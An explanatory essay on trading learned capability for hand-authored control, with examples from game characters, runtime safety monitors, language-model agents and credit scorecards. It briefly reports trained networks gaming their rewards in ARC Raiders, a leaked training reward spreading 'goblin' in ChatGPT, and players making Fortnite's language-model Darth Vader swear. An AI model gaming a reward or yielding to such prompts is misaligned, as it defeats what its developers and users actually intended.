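# Why Practitioners Choose Hand-Authored Over Learned Behavior When Control Matters

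## Hand-authored behavior, learned behavior and what control means

Hand-authored behavior in a computer system follows conditions and responses that people have written down. Learned behavior comes from fitting a model to data or rewards, without anyone writing the individual responses. Over the past fifteen years, learned models have overtaken hand-written programs at recognizing images, translating text and many other tasks. Even so, game studios, lenders, aircraft engineers, hospitals and search companies that could have used a learned model kept their rules, scripts or points tables, or let the model work only within them.

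Firms that build on language models also limit learned behavior to keep control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 live or pilot agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools over many steps. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and the researchers concluded that organizations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". The percentage is rough because respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks.

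The loss in such a trade is usually easy to state as some points of accuracy or some tasks the system cannot do. The gain is called control, which consists of several abilities, and a system can have some without the others.

### Rules, scripts, state machines and models

A rule pairs a condition with a response, as when a cash machine refuses any withdrawal above the daily limit. A script is a fixed sequence of steps, perhaps with a few branches, like an automated call that confirms a dental appointment and asks the patient to press 1 or 2. A state machine adds memory. It is always in exactly one of a short list of states, and its designers specify which events move it from one state to another. A washing machine, for example, fills, washes, rinses and spins, and its door button works in only some of those states.

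A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. An email spam filter is a familiar case. People label messages as spam or not spam, and the training procedure finds patterns that separate the two groups. The filter then uses those patterns to sort new mail, without anyone having written a definition of spam.

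A large language model, such as the chatbot that drafts a letter to a landlord, is a learned model that produces text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how it works. The model gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of one) in a fixed vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations. Nobody can review them all in advance, but the dentist's receptionist can listen to every branch of the recorded call in a few minutes.

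The line between hand-authored and learned behavior is blurred in practice, because many systems that their makers call hand-crafted have fitted numbers inside a structure that people chose. A scorecard, for example, is a table that gives points for each answer and adds them up. People choose the questions and decide to add the points, but a statistical procedure may set the point values. Search engineers have similarly fitted the curves inside hand-made ranking signals. It is still reasonable to call such systems hand-authored, because people wrote the conditions and the form of the response and can read every number in the result.

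European law draws the line differently. The EU's AI Act excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to identify these systems. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules that doctors supplied, as AI, but not a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a predefined formula. They also exclude systems that speed up or approximate long-established methods such as logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a scorecard, although the Commission grants that these systems have some capacity to infer. A later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier example. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says that no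 automatic determination is possible.

### Five parts of control

An online shop could write a rule that refunds any item that cost less than $200 and comes back within 30 days, and sends all other cases to staff. Or it could train a model on several years of staff decisions about refunds. The two approaches differ in five abilities that together make up control.

The shop's manager can specify the rule's behavior in advance, down to the day and the dollar. With the model, she can only choose the examples and hope it learns the policy she wants. This loss of control is inherent in machine learning. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) observes that machine learning is needed exactly when developers cannot express the desired behavior in software logic without depending on outside data. When they can specify the behavior fully, they have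 much less reason to train a model.

Verification means checking, before release, that the system does what its makers specified. A tester can cover the refund rule with a handful of cases on either side of 30 days and $200. A large neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, has no such short list of boundaries to test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees the behavior. Researchers can prove properties of some networks, but complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts "remains out of reach", according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Hand-written software has a milder version of this problem, because a few hundred interacting rules also have more combinations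 than anyone will test.

With a hand-written rule, the shop can explain a refusal by pointing to the condition that failed, such as a parcel that came back on day 34, after the deadline. A neural network's refusal results from arithmetic on millions or billions of weights, and a plain-language reason that someone attaches afterwards may not match what the arithmetic did. Without a reliable explanation, engineers also have trouble diagnosing and repairing failures.

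Repair, another part of control, means fixing one fault without disturbing the rest. With hand-written rules, the shop can exempt swimwear from refunds by adding a line. In a learned model the signals are mixed together, which makes isolated changes difficult. Sculley and his co-authors call this the CACE principle, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless example in detail. After the company released GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators traced the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored outputs with creature words more highly in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI had applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, yet during training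 creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but the next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training, so OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop the model from mentioning goblins.

The last ability is assigning responsibility. The shop can say who approved the 30-day limit. If it used a model instead, it would still be liable for the answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 ruling in which a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell people. But inside the company, it would be hard to trace a bad answer back to a decision that a particular person made and could have made differently.

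### Predictable and deterministic

People often confuse determinism with predictability. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same input and state. Predictability also depends on what a person can foresee. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines perceived predictability as how far users believe they can foresee what a system will do. A game character that picks at random among three lines of dialogue is not deterministic, but its writer knows everything it can say.

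A neural network with fixed weights is, in principle, a deterministic function. Language models vary from run to run mainly because the decoder usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, using a pseudo-random generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the run repeats exactly if engineers fix the generator's state, the model, the input and the numerical conditions.

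In practice, the numerical conditions are the difficult part. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes the decoder always take the highest-scoring token, but the output often still varies, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the decoder picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that batch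 size no longer affected it, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer.

So engineers can make a model deterministic, but determinism alone doesn't let them predict its answer or how a slightly different prompt would change it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) compares neural networks to the weather, which follows fixed laws but is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions. It cites a finding that changing a single weight by around 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training can alter the outcome as much as starting again from entirely random weights. Determinism also doesn't remove unwanted behavior, so a perfectly repeatable GPT-5.4 would still have produced goblins.

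Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency and predictability separately. To measure consistency, they ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model supported it. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Always succeeding and always failing both score 1, succeeding half the time scores 0, and four successes out of five score only 0.36. By this measure, even the newest models in the study were no more than modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. They define predictability as how well a model's stated confidence tracks its actual success, and recent models had improved noticeably on one part of it, calibration. They also take from safety engineering the principle that failures people can foresee are better than surprising ones,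 even if the surprises are rare, and much of the case for hand-authored behavior rests on this principle.

### Four hybrid arrangements

Most practitioners can use both hand-authored rules and a learned model. In a hybrid design, each controls a defined part of the system's behavior.

Engineers can write rules that select among learned skills. A warehouse robot may have a trained skill for grasping odd-shaped objects, while a hand-written state machine controls when it approaches the shelf, grasps, or stops and calls for help. Engineers can then check the order of events by reading the state machine, but they can't judge the quality of each grasp that way.

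Rules can also check a model's output. The classic example is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into three components. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned model, does the work but has no guarantee. A simple safe controller can halt the system or steer it out of danger. A small runtime monitor decides from moment to moment which of the two controllers to use. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the safe controller, so the high-performance controller can be arbitrarily complex. However, someone must be able to specify what counts as danger, which is feasible for "too close to the ground" but much harder for "bad advice".

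Practitioners can also restrict the form of a learned model. A lender might let a computer fit the numbers but require that the result be a table of points that add up, and that a missed payment never raise the score. Training then searches only among models that meet those conditions. The conditions therefore hold for every possible input without any testing, but the lender gives up any extra accuracy the excluded models would have had.

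Finally, people can rewrite learned patterns as rules. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) did this for software that assigns jobs to the machines in a computing cluster. Its method trains a neural network by trial and error, records what the network does in many situations, and fits a decision tree (a readable series of yes-or-no questions) to those records. Training the network first was worthwhile because decision trees trained directly on such problems had done poorly even on simple ones.

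Google uses a related method at full scale. Its AlphaEvolve system has language models write and revise short programs and keeps the ones that score well. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one such program had been helping to place jobs in Google's data centers for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The program takes the processor time and memory that a job needs and that a machine has free, and computes a score from a few ratios of those numbers. Google chose it over a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read, debug and predict it. The program is learned behavior, since no person wrote it, but engineers can verify and repair it much as if one of them had.

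### Putting a price on the trade

A rough formula brings the considerations together:

**value per decision = share right × gain − rate of serious errors × cost of one − upkeep**

Gain is the value of one correct decision. Ordinary mistakes produce no gain and no further loss. Upkeep is the expense per decision of maintaining the rules or of retraining and monitoring the model. The middle term is the standard engineering definition of risk, probability times severity, which Rabanser and colleagues also use in their safety score.

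In this purely illustrative example, a learned system is right 95% of the time and a set of rules 88% of the time. The learned system makes a serious error once in 1,000 decisions and the rules once in 10,000. A correct decision has a gain of 1, and upkeep is the same for both. Per decision, the learned system gains 0.07 more from ordinary accuracy, but its expected harm is higher by 0.0009 times the harm of a serious error. The two systems are equal when the harm of a serious error is 0.07 / 0.0009, or about 78 times the gain from a correct decision.

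| Cost of one serious error (gain = 1) | Learned system, before upkeep | Rules, before upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.940 | 0.879 |
| 78 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| 500 | 0.450 | 0.830 |
| 1,000 | −0.050 | 0.780 |

A serious error can easily cost a company 78 times what a correct answer saves. If a correct answer saves a dollar of staff time, the rules come out ahead once a serious error costs $78. In film recommendation, no single error does anywhere near 78 times as much harm as a correct recommendation does good, so the learned system is clearly better.

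Rule sets and learned models will rarely need equal upkeep. As a rule set grows, someone has to keep its exceptions from conflicting. Models need maintenance too, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old language models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break workflows built around the old model's habits. An average can also hide a catastrophic failure, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. A legal duty to explain decisions works in a similar way, since a system that cannot meet it is ruled out whatever its value per decision.

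The rate of serious errors is the least reliable input. If the learned system's rate is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the break-even cost rises from 78 to 700. If it is 1 in 10,000, the same as the rules' rate, no cost is high enough to favor the rules. Teams often do not know which rate is right, because failures this rare take an enormous number of trials to count. In that situation, a written limit on what the system may do has a benefit the formula leaves out, since it can cap the damage from an error even when nobody has been able to estimate how often it occurs.

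## Enemies and other characters in video games

Studios still write most video-game enemies by hand. An enemy exists to give the player a certain experience, and designers want to decide what that experience is. They choose hand-authoring even though a bad move by an enemy injures nobody and learned programs have been good at games for years. By 2019, these programs could beat professional players of StarCraft II and Dota 2.

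### How a behavior tree runs a guard

Designers could build a guard as a state machine with states for searching, shooting, hiding and fetching ammunition. They would then have to specify which events move the guard from one state to another. Four states can have up to 12 such transitions, and a fifth adds up to eight more.

A behavior tree avoids much of this work by putting the options in order of priority. It is a branching list of conditions and actions, which the game reads again from the top many times a second. A small tree for a guard might have four branches:

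1. If the guard is out of ammunition, it fetches some.
2. If its health is below half, it hides.
3. If it can see the player, it shoots.
4. Otherwise, it searches.

Each of the first three branches is a "sequence", in which the game performs the action only if the condition holds. A "selector" joins the four branches, so the game tries them in order and stops at the first one that works.

Suppose the guard has six bullets and 40 of its 100 health points, and the player is standing in front of it. The guard has ammunition, so the first condition fails and the game moves to the second branch. The guard's health is below half, so it runs for cover. The game stops there and doesn't check whether the player is in sight. If the guard then picks up a medical kit that restores it to 80 points, the game reaches the third branch on the next pass, and the guard shoots if it can still see the player.

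A designer who wants a braver guard can swap the second and third branches. Three true-or-false conditions make eight possible situations, and the swap changes the guard's behavior in only one. When it has ammunition, is hurt and can see the player, it now shoots instead of hiding. A tester can check all eight situations in a few minutes. A single neural network would make such an isolated change difficult.

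### What character builders wanted in 2020

*It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with 17 people who created characters for commercial games. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The studio staff mostly used state machines, behavior trees and similar methods, while the lab staff used machine learning and built demonstrations rather than finished products.

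Seven of the 17 stressed the designer's control over characters, but even hand-authored systems did not always provide it. A behavior tree, for example, gives control only to people who can edit it. One designer worked with trees whose logic sat mostly inside blocks of code that only engineers could write, and could do little alone except reorder the blocks.

Developers also wanted behavior that players could read. An enemy in a shooting game is meant to lose, and players need to anticipate its moves or notice that it has spotted them. Designers often have characters shout what they are doing. This is called barking, and it also makes simple logic look cleverer. Two developers found it harder to build a good opponent for a novice than for an expert. Training is best at making opponents skillful, and these developers' opponents were already more skillful than they needed to be.

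Machine learning also slowed developers down. Commercial games are hard to run faster than normal speed, so a learning program collects samples slowly. One engineer was collecting five samples a second, needed a couple of million, and expected to wait a couple of weeks before the program learned anything meaningful. A designer in a research lab said each experiment took days and the team had to run them one after another, which limited how many ideas they could try. Computing time in the finished game was scarce too. One studio engineer had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware, or about an eighth of a millisecond each.

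The interviewees had many complaints about their own methods. Some used utility systems, which score every possible action and pick the highest-scoring one. Tuning the many numbers behind those scores was tedious, and one engineer said that changing one set of inputs without a matching change elsewhere soon produced "dangerous behaviour accidentally". Another team put a huge boss monster on a map made for small creatures. Players hid where it could not reach them, and it stood still until the team wrote a script that made it back away to lure them out. Developers have to add more fixes like this as a game grows.

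The sample was small and came through personal referrals. The interviews are also six years old, but game developers who have since tried to ship learned characters describe many of the same difficulties.

### Two tests of learned skills inside a tree

In a hybrid design, a behavior tree can decide what a character does while trained networks decide how it does it. In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*, Liu, Cann and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker AMD tested this by comparing three versions of one character in a small shooting game they built, inspired by the human enemies in *The Last of Us*. NPCs, or non-player characters, are characters the game controls, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with rewards.

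The first version was a behavior tree much like the guard's, with hand-written actions. In combat, for example, the character turned toward its target and fired. The second version, a hybrid, used the same tree, but a separate small network carried out each action. The combat network was trained with a reward of 0.1 for each hit and 1 for a kill. In the third version, a single network controlled everything. It was trained for 40 million steps in five stages, each of which added new skills. Without the stages, single networks learned almost nothing.

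All three versions always beat an opponent that stood still. The researchers then used an aggressive opponent that never fled or hid and had advantages such as unlimited ammunition.

| | Behavior tree | Hybrid | Purely learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the aggressive opponent | 59% | 53% | 41% |
| Average damage dealt | 170 | 150 | 138 |
| Average length of a match, in steps | 1,840 | 3,969 | 3,837 |
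| Frames per second, one character | 262 | 211 | 216 |
| Frames per second, ten characters | 156 | 101 | 116 |

With ten characters without controllers, the game ran at 189 frames per second, or 5.3 milliseconds per frame. Ten behavior trees added about 1.1 milliseconds, and ten hybrids added about 4.6. At 60 frames per second, a game has 16.7 milliseconds per frame for everything, including graphics, so the ten hybrids would use more than a quarter of that time. AMD had not yet tried standard optimizations, such as running several characters through a network at once.

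The hybrid did better on variety, at least as Liu and colleagues measured it. The behavior tree's matches were short and similar in length, while matches in the other two versions varied widely in length. The researchers take this as a sign of more varied play, but it could also mean that the characters sometimes wandered about. No human players judged which version was more fun.

AMD makes Schola, the free training software used in the test, so it had reason to want the hybrid to win. That makes the behavior tree's better score more believable, but the gap may still be due to chance. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of matches behind the win rates, and it would take roughly 520 matches per version to distinguish 59% from 53% with the usual 95% confidence. The aggressive opponent was also a simplified copy of the hand-written tree, which may have favored one version or another. The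 test shows that developers can build such a hybrid with ordinary tools and that it can come close to a behavior tree in skill, but it can't show whether players would prefer the hybrid.

Gotojuch's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning*, combines learned and hand-written behavior in 60 Seconds!, a game already on sale. Players have a minute to grab supplies and reach a shelter. Gotojuch trained networks to imitate the top-scoring 7% of more than eight million recorded playthroughs. One network made the high-level choice of what to pursue, and another chose the specific target. A hand-written behavior tree handled everything else and could take over from either network.

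The tree did better without the two networks. Over 1,000 playthroughs, the fully hand-written version finished 57% of its games, compared with at most 15% when both networks were switched on. Gotojuch then turned off the network for high-level choices and let the tree make them, which raised the best hybrid to 51%. Even this version collected less than the hand-written one, which chose its targets partly at random. On five new levels, 18,947 human players finished 89% of their games after a first practice round, compared with 59% for the hybrid.

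Gotojuch attributes much of the failure to training. The learning software crashed when he used one of his intended methods, it accepted only a fraction of his recorded games, and the networks probably received too little information about their surroundings. Better-trained networks might well have beaten the tree. But even with a huge dataset, the studio's cooperation and his own industry experience, he concluded that developers usually find simpler methods easier and cheaper. The tree did let him remove the worse network without rebuilding the character.

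### Learned walking in ARC Raiders

ARC Raiders, which the studio Embark released in October 2025, is a commercial hit with a hybrid design. Players scavenge in a ruined world and fight each other and machines called ARC, some of which walk on legs. The machines obey simulated physics, so an explosion can throw one against a wall or tear off a part. Animators can't prepare a movement for every push on every slope, so Embark borrowed methods from robotics and trained neural networks to control how the machines walk. In Push Square's *As ARC Raiders Takes Off, Developer Embark Defends Its Use of AI* (2025), chief creative officer Stefan Strandberg gives the example of a machine that loses a leg and tries to rebalance.

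People still write the logic that decides what the enemies do. In 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine-learning research at Embark, explains that if a box is in the way, the behavior tree may direct the machine to move forward, and the network determines whether it goes over the box or around it. Flying drones don't need learning because conventional control methods work for them. Design director Virgil Watkins told PC Gamer, in *Arc Raiders full interview*, that machine learning isn't used for any of the behaviors or attacks.

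Many players speculated that the machines were learning from them. Singh-Blom says they are not. When his team sees something interesting in a player's video, it may build a training exercise to encourage more of it, but players see the result only after the team has trained a new network. The studio's publicity may have added to the confusion. The abstract for *Learning to Move* (2026), Singh-Blom's talk at the Game Developers Conference in March, describes AI taught to "fight with intent", a stronger claim than he and Watkins made in interviews.

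Embark gave up some control to get this behavior. In *The Evolution of ARC Raiders EP3*, a documentary with interviews from 2024, developers recall wanting boss fights like those in Dark Souls, where players learn an enemy's fixed pattern of attacks. Physics meant they couldn't guarantee such patterns, because a slope or a stray grenade could disrupt them. The team decided that unplanned moments were worth losing that predictability.

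Learning then added its own problems. The team could not adjust a finished network and had to train it again. Designers would ask for something like a stomping attack, and the machine-learning team would deliver it three months later, after the designers had worked around the problem. Networks also learned unintended ways to collect rewards. One was supposed to make a machine walk to a flag, which moved away whenever the machine touched it. The reward grew as the machine got closer, so the network learned to stop the machine just short of the flag and keep it there. Another network lifted all but two of the machine's legs because it moved faster that way, but the machine looked silly instead of menacing.

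Embark's most useful change was to replace one large network per machine with several smaller ones for jobs such as patrolling, assault and close combat. Designers could then combine these without involving the machine-learning team each time. The studio also guided the training with sample animations and added help by hand where learning fell short. According to *Arc Raiders’ enemies quietly cheat physics with an under-the-hood “magic” aid*, Singh-Blom said at a conference that a coded turning force helps damaged machines keep chasing players when ordinary physics would leave them stuck.

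All this took five to ten people several years, and Singh-Blom told 80 Level that Embark almost cut the system more than once. The documentary describes a prototype of a large enemy that didn't use machine learning. Developers could tell it exactly where to stop and put its feet, but it took a lot of work too, keeping a couple of animators busy full time for six months. Singh-Blom expects to hand more decisions to the networks as they improve, so the division of labor may shift.

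### Gran Turismo Sophy

In racing games, the case for learning is much stronger. The built-in opponent in Gran Turismo 7 follows a path that a human expert set in advance, as *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) explains. In GamesBeat's *The breakthrough AI racing agent GT Sophy debuts for Gran Turismo 7*, Sony AI's chief operating officer, Michael Spranger, called that opponent too weak to train against. Sony AI and the game's studio, Polyphony Digital, used reinforcement learning to build a replacement, Gran Turismo Sophy, which can outrace the best human players.

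A race has a measurable goal, and motorsport already has written rules, so developers can express much of what they want as a reward, though they still have to write it. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), learning experts and game designers refined Sophy's reward over time, and it covers the rules of racing as well as speed. The designers control how the driving is scored rather than the driving itself, so their control is less direct.

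Polyphony also limited where players could race against Sophy. The first public version, in 2023, was a temporary event with four cars and four tracks. A Sony AI researcher explained in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* that early versions could master one car but drove others badly, so the team changed the training to cover hundreds. By that November, Sophy could drive 340 cars on nine tracks, according to Polyphony Digital's *'Gran Turismo Sophy 2.0' Now Available in Gran Turismo 7*. In March 2025, Sony AI added Sophy to the mode in which players set up their own races (Sony AI, 2025). The learned system has lasted and spread in a game where many players want an opponent that drives as well as possible.

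### Characters that use language models

Language models let characters hold conversations that nobody has written or checked in advance. In May 2025 Epic Games gave Fortnite a Darth Vader who answered players aloud. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic issued a fix the same day.

Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*, reviewed 42 papers on characters driven by large language models and found that few included guardrails that work during play. Reported response times ran from 2.6 to 15 seconds, whereas one studio allowed three milliseconds for 24 opponents. Besides delay, the researchers list five barriers to commercial use: quality assurance, cost when many people play, keeping multiplayer games synchronized, age ratings and translation. Several of these arise from the lack of a finished script, since testers, ratings boards and translators normally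 work from existing lines.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), found that general-purpose models give games new ways to take in and act on language but do not remove the need for structure specific to each game. In one experimental game, for instance, players state new rules in plain language, a model translates them into a restricted set of commands, and the game checks each command before carrying it out.

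*Bounded Autonomy* (2026), by Guo, Wang and colleagues at Kotoko AI, describes how they added such structure to their online social game and what happened when they gave its language-model characters broad freedom. Some characters fixated on a single idea, and some attempted inappropriate or impossible actions. Because the characters responded to each other, one character's odd behavior could take over a whole room. Players ended up either directing every move or giving up control to characters that no longer felt like part of a game.

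The team kept the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but limited characters to 378 prepared actions, each with its own animation and effects. The model names an action, and a second program looks for the closest match on the list. If nothing is close enough, the character performs a safe default action. Another rule removes actions that contradict the character's mood, so a happy character can't act out anger.

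A simple formula keeps conversations from running on forever. The chance that a character responds is

**P(s) = 1 − 0.2 × (s − 1), with a minimum of 0**

where s is 1 for something a character does unprompted, 2 for the first reply, 3 for the reply to that, and so on. The first reply is therefore certain if nothing more urgent comes up, the second has an 80% chance, and a sixth can never happen. A chain reaches five replies only about 4% of the time (1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2). The designers chose the 0.2 by hand and don't claim that it is the best value, but they can change it in a moment and calculate the effect before any player sees it. Players can also "whisper" a suggestion to a character, which influences its next move without dictating it.

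Other developers use the model only before the game is released. Three of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed describe systems that generate material in advance. In one, a language model writes several emotional variants of each line of dialogue, and a much simpler program picks among them during play. Players don't have to wait for a model, and writers can read every line first. Models can now write much of a game's code before release, too. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Fable 5.2 generate the first version of a browser-based shooter from one prompt in about eight hours. Developers can read and edit code like this, so they could have a model draft an enemy's behavior tree and still change one branch by hand.

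## Credit scoring

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders have long calculated such scores with scorecards, which add up points for facts such as a missed payment or a long credit history. Models that learn more freely from data predict defaults slightly better, but many lenders have kept scorecards. A lender in the United States must tell the people it refuses why it refused them, and a scorecard makes the reasons easy to find.

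### Building a scorecard

The builder starts with past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, and chooses which facts about the borrowers to use. She then cuts each fact into ranges, called bins. The share of available credit that a person is using, known as utilization, might have three bins. For each bin she calculates a "weight of evidence":

**weight of evidence = ln(bin's share of all good loans ÷ bin's share of all bad loans)**

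Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that out of 10,000 borrowers, 9,500 repaid and 500 defaulted.

| Utilization | Good loans | Bad loans | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 2,850 (30%) | 50 (10%) | +1.10 |
| 30–89% | 5,700 (60%) | 300 (60%) | 0 |
| 90% or more | 950 (10%) | 150 (30%) | −1.10 |

The middle bin has the same mix of good and bad loans as the whole group, so knowing a borrower is in it doesn't change their estimated risk, and its weight is 0.

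If utilization were the only fact on the card, the builder could almost stop here. But people who have used up their credit also tend to miss payments, and giving both facts their full weight would count much of the same warning twice. Logistic regression corrects for the overlap by fitting a multiplier for each fact:

**ln(odds) = a + b₁ × W₁ + b₂ × W₂ + …**

The odds are the number of good loans to expect for each bad one, and each W is the weight of evidence for the applicant's bin. The procedure finds the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

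People then check the result and overrule parts of it. If a bin holds only a few dozen borrowers, its weight may be due to chance, so the builder merges it with a neighboring bin. If a negative multiplier would make the card reward high utilization, the builder drops the variable or forces the multiplier to be positive.

The last step turns the odds into a convenient number:

**score = offset + factor × ln(odds)**

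The lender might decide that a score of 600 should mean 50 to 1 odds of repayment and that every 20 points should double the odds. The factor is then 20 ÷ ln 2, or 28.85, and the offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487. A score of 620 means 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1, or one default in 26 loans. Suppose the regression gave 2.94 for a and 0.7 for the utilization multiplier. Every applicant starts from 487 + 28.85 × 2.94, or about 572 points, and an applicant with utilization of 90% or more loses 28.85 × 0.7 × 1.10, or about 22 points.

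People wrote the list of facts, the bins, the rule that points add up, the scale, the overrides and the pass mark. The weights of evidence and the multipliers came from the data. Anyone with the scorecard can read all of these.

FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, uses several scorecards at once. According to its 2018 white paper *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*, a typical scorecard has 12 to 20 variables, and FICO Score 9 assigns each person to one of 13 scorecards, each for a group such as people with short credit histories. The same fact can therefore earn different points in different groups, which a single scorecard would not allow.

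### From points to reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, they must state the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to tell applicants that their score was too low. One acceptable method, according to *Comment for 1002.9* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and to give as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short.

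The points in this example come from an illustrative scorecard in FICO's white paper. The applicant, the averages and the pass mark of 250 are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Her points | Average near pass mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last serious delinquency | 8 months | 15 | 50 | −35 |
| Utilization | 60% | 25 | 45 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 months | 60 | 55 | +5 |
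| Credit inquiries in last 6 months | 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Number of bank cards | 2 | 55 | 52 | +3 |
| Total | | 215 | 252 | −37 |

The lender would name the delinquency and the utilization. The card also shows what would change the decision. A delinquency at least 24 months old earns 55 points instead of 15, so if nothing else got worse, she would pass in 16 months.

This works because the score is a sum of points, so her utilization lowers her score by the same 20 points whatever else is in her file. The reasons still depend partly on which comparison the lender chooses, because the commentary also lets lenders compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. If that average for credit history were 70 points, she would fall 10 short and might get a third reason, although her score would be the same. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help anyone, and a lender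 can list a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining why it counted against the applicant.

### Reasons from a learned model

The main alternative to the scorecard is a set of boosted trees. A training program builds thousands of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. One tree may test utilization and then, depending on the result, total debt. The effect of one fact can therefore depend on another, so you can't look up its points in a single column.

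Lenders can use explanation tools to estimate what each fact contributed to an applicant's score. A common method, Shapley values, switches the applicant's facts from a baseline to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. For a scorecard, with the average applicant as the baseline, this gives exactly the differences that the CFPB's method uses. The results are harder to interpret for a model with interactions. Suppose a model subtracts 40 points only if an applicant has both high utilization and several new accounts. The method attributes all 40 points to whichever fact it switches second, so each fact averages 20. The applicant could recover all 40 points by fixing either one, but the two figures don't show this.

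In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that explanation tools only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the CFPB concluded that lenders may not pick the closest reason from a sample checklist if that reason is inaccurate.

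The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 documents that the bureau dropped that day because it no longer wanted to issue guidance in general, and *Consumer Financial Protection Act*, a page by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the bureau did not dispute their content. Lenders no longer have the bureau's interpretation of how the duty to give specific reasons applies to machine learning, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B still impose that duty. A revision of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but the three major changes listed in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern other matters, such as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group.

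The research organization FinRegLab worked with Stanford researchers to test several tools for explaining learned models in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). Some tools reliably identified facts that mattered to a model's decisions, but quality varied, and no tool was best at everything. A lender can probably get usable reasons from a learned model, but it has to test the explanation tool as well as the model, whereas with a scorecard it can find the reasons by subtracting points.

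### European rules and the definition of AI

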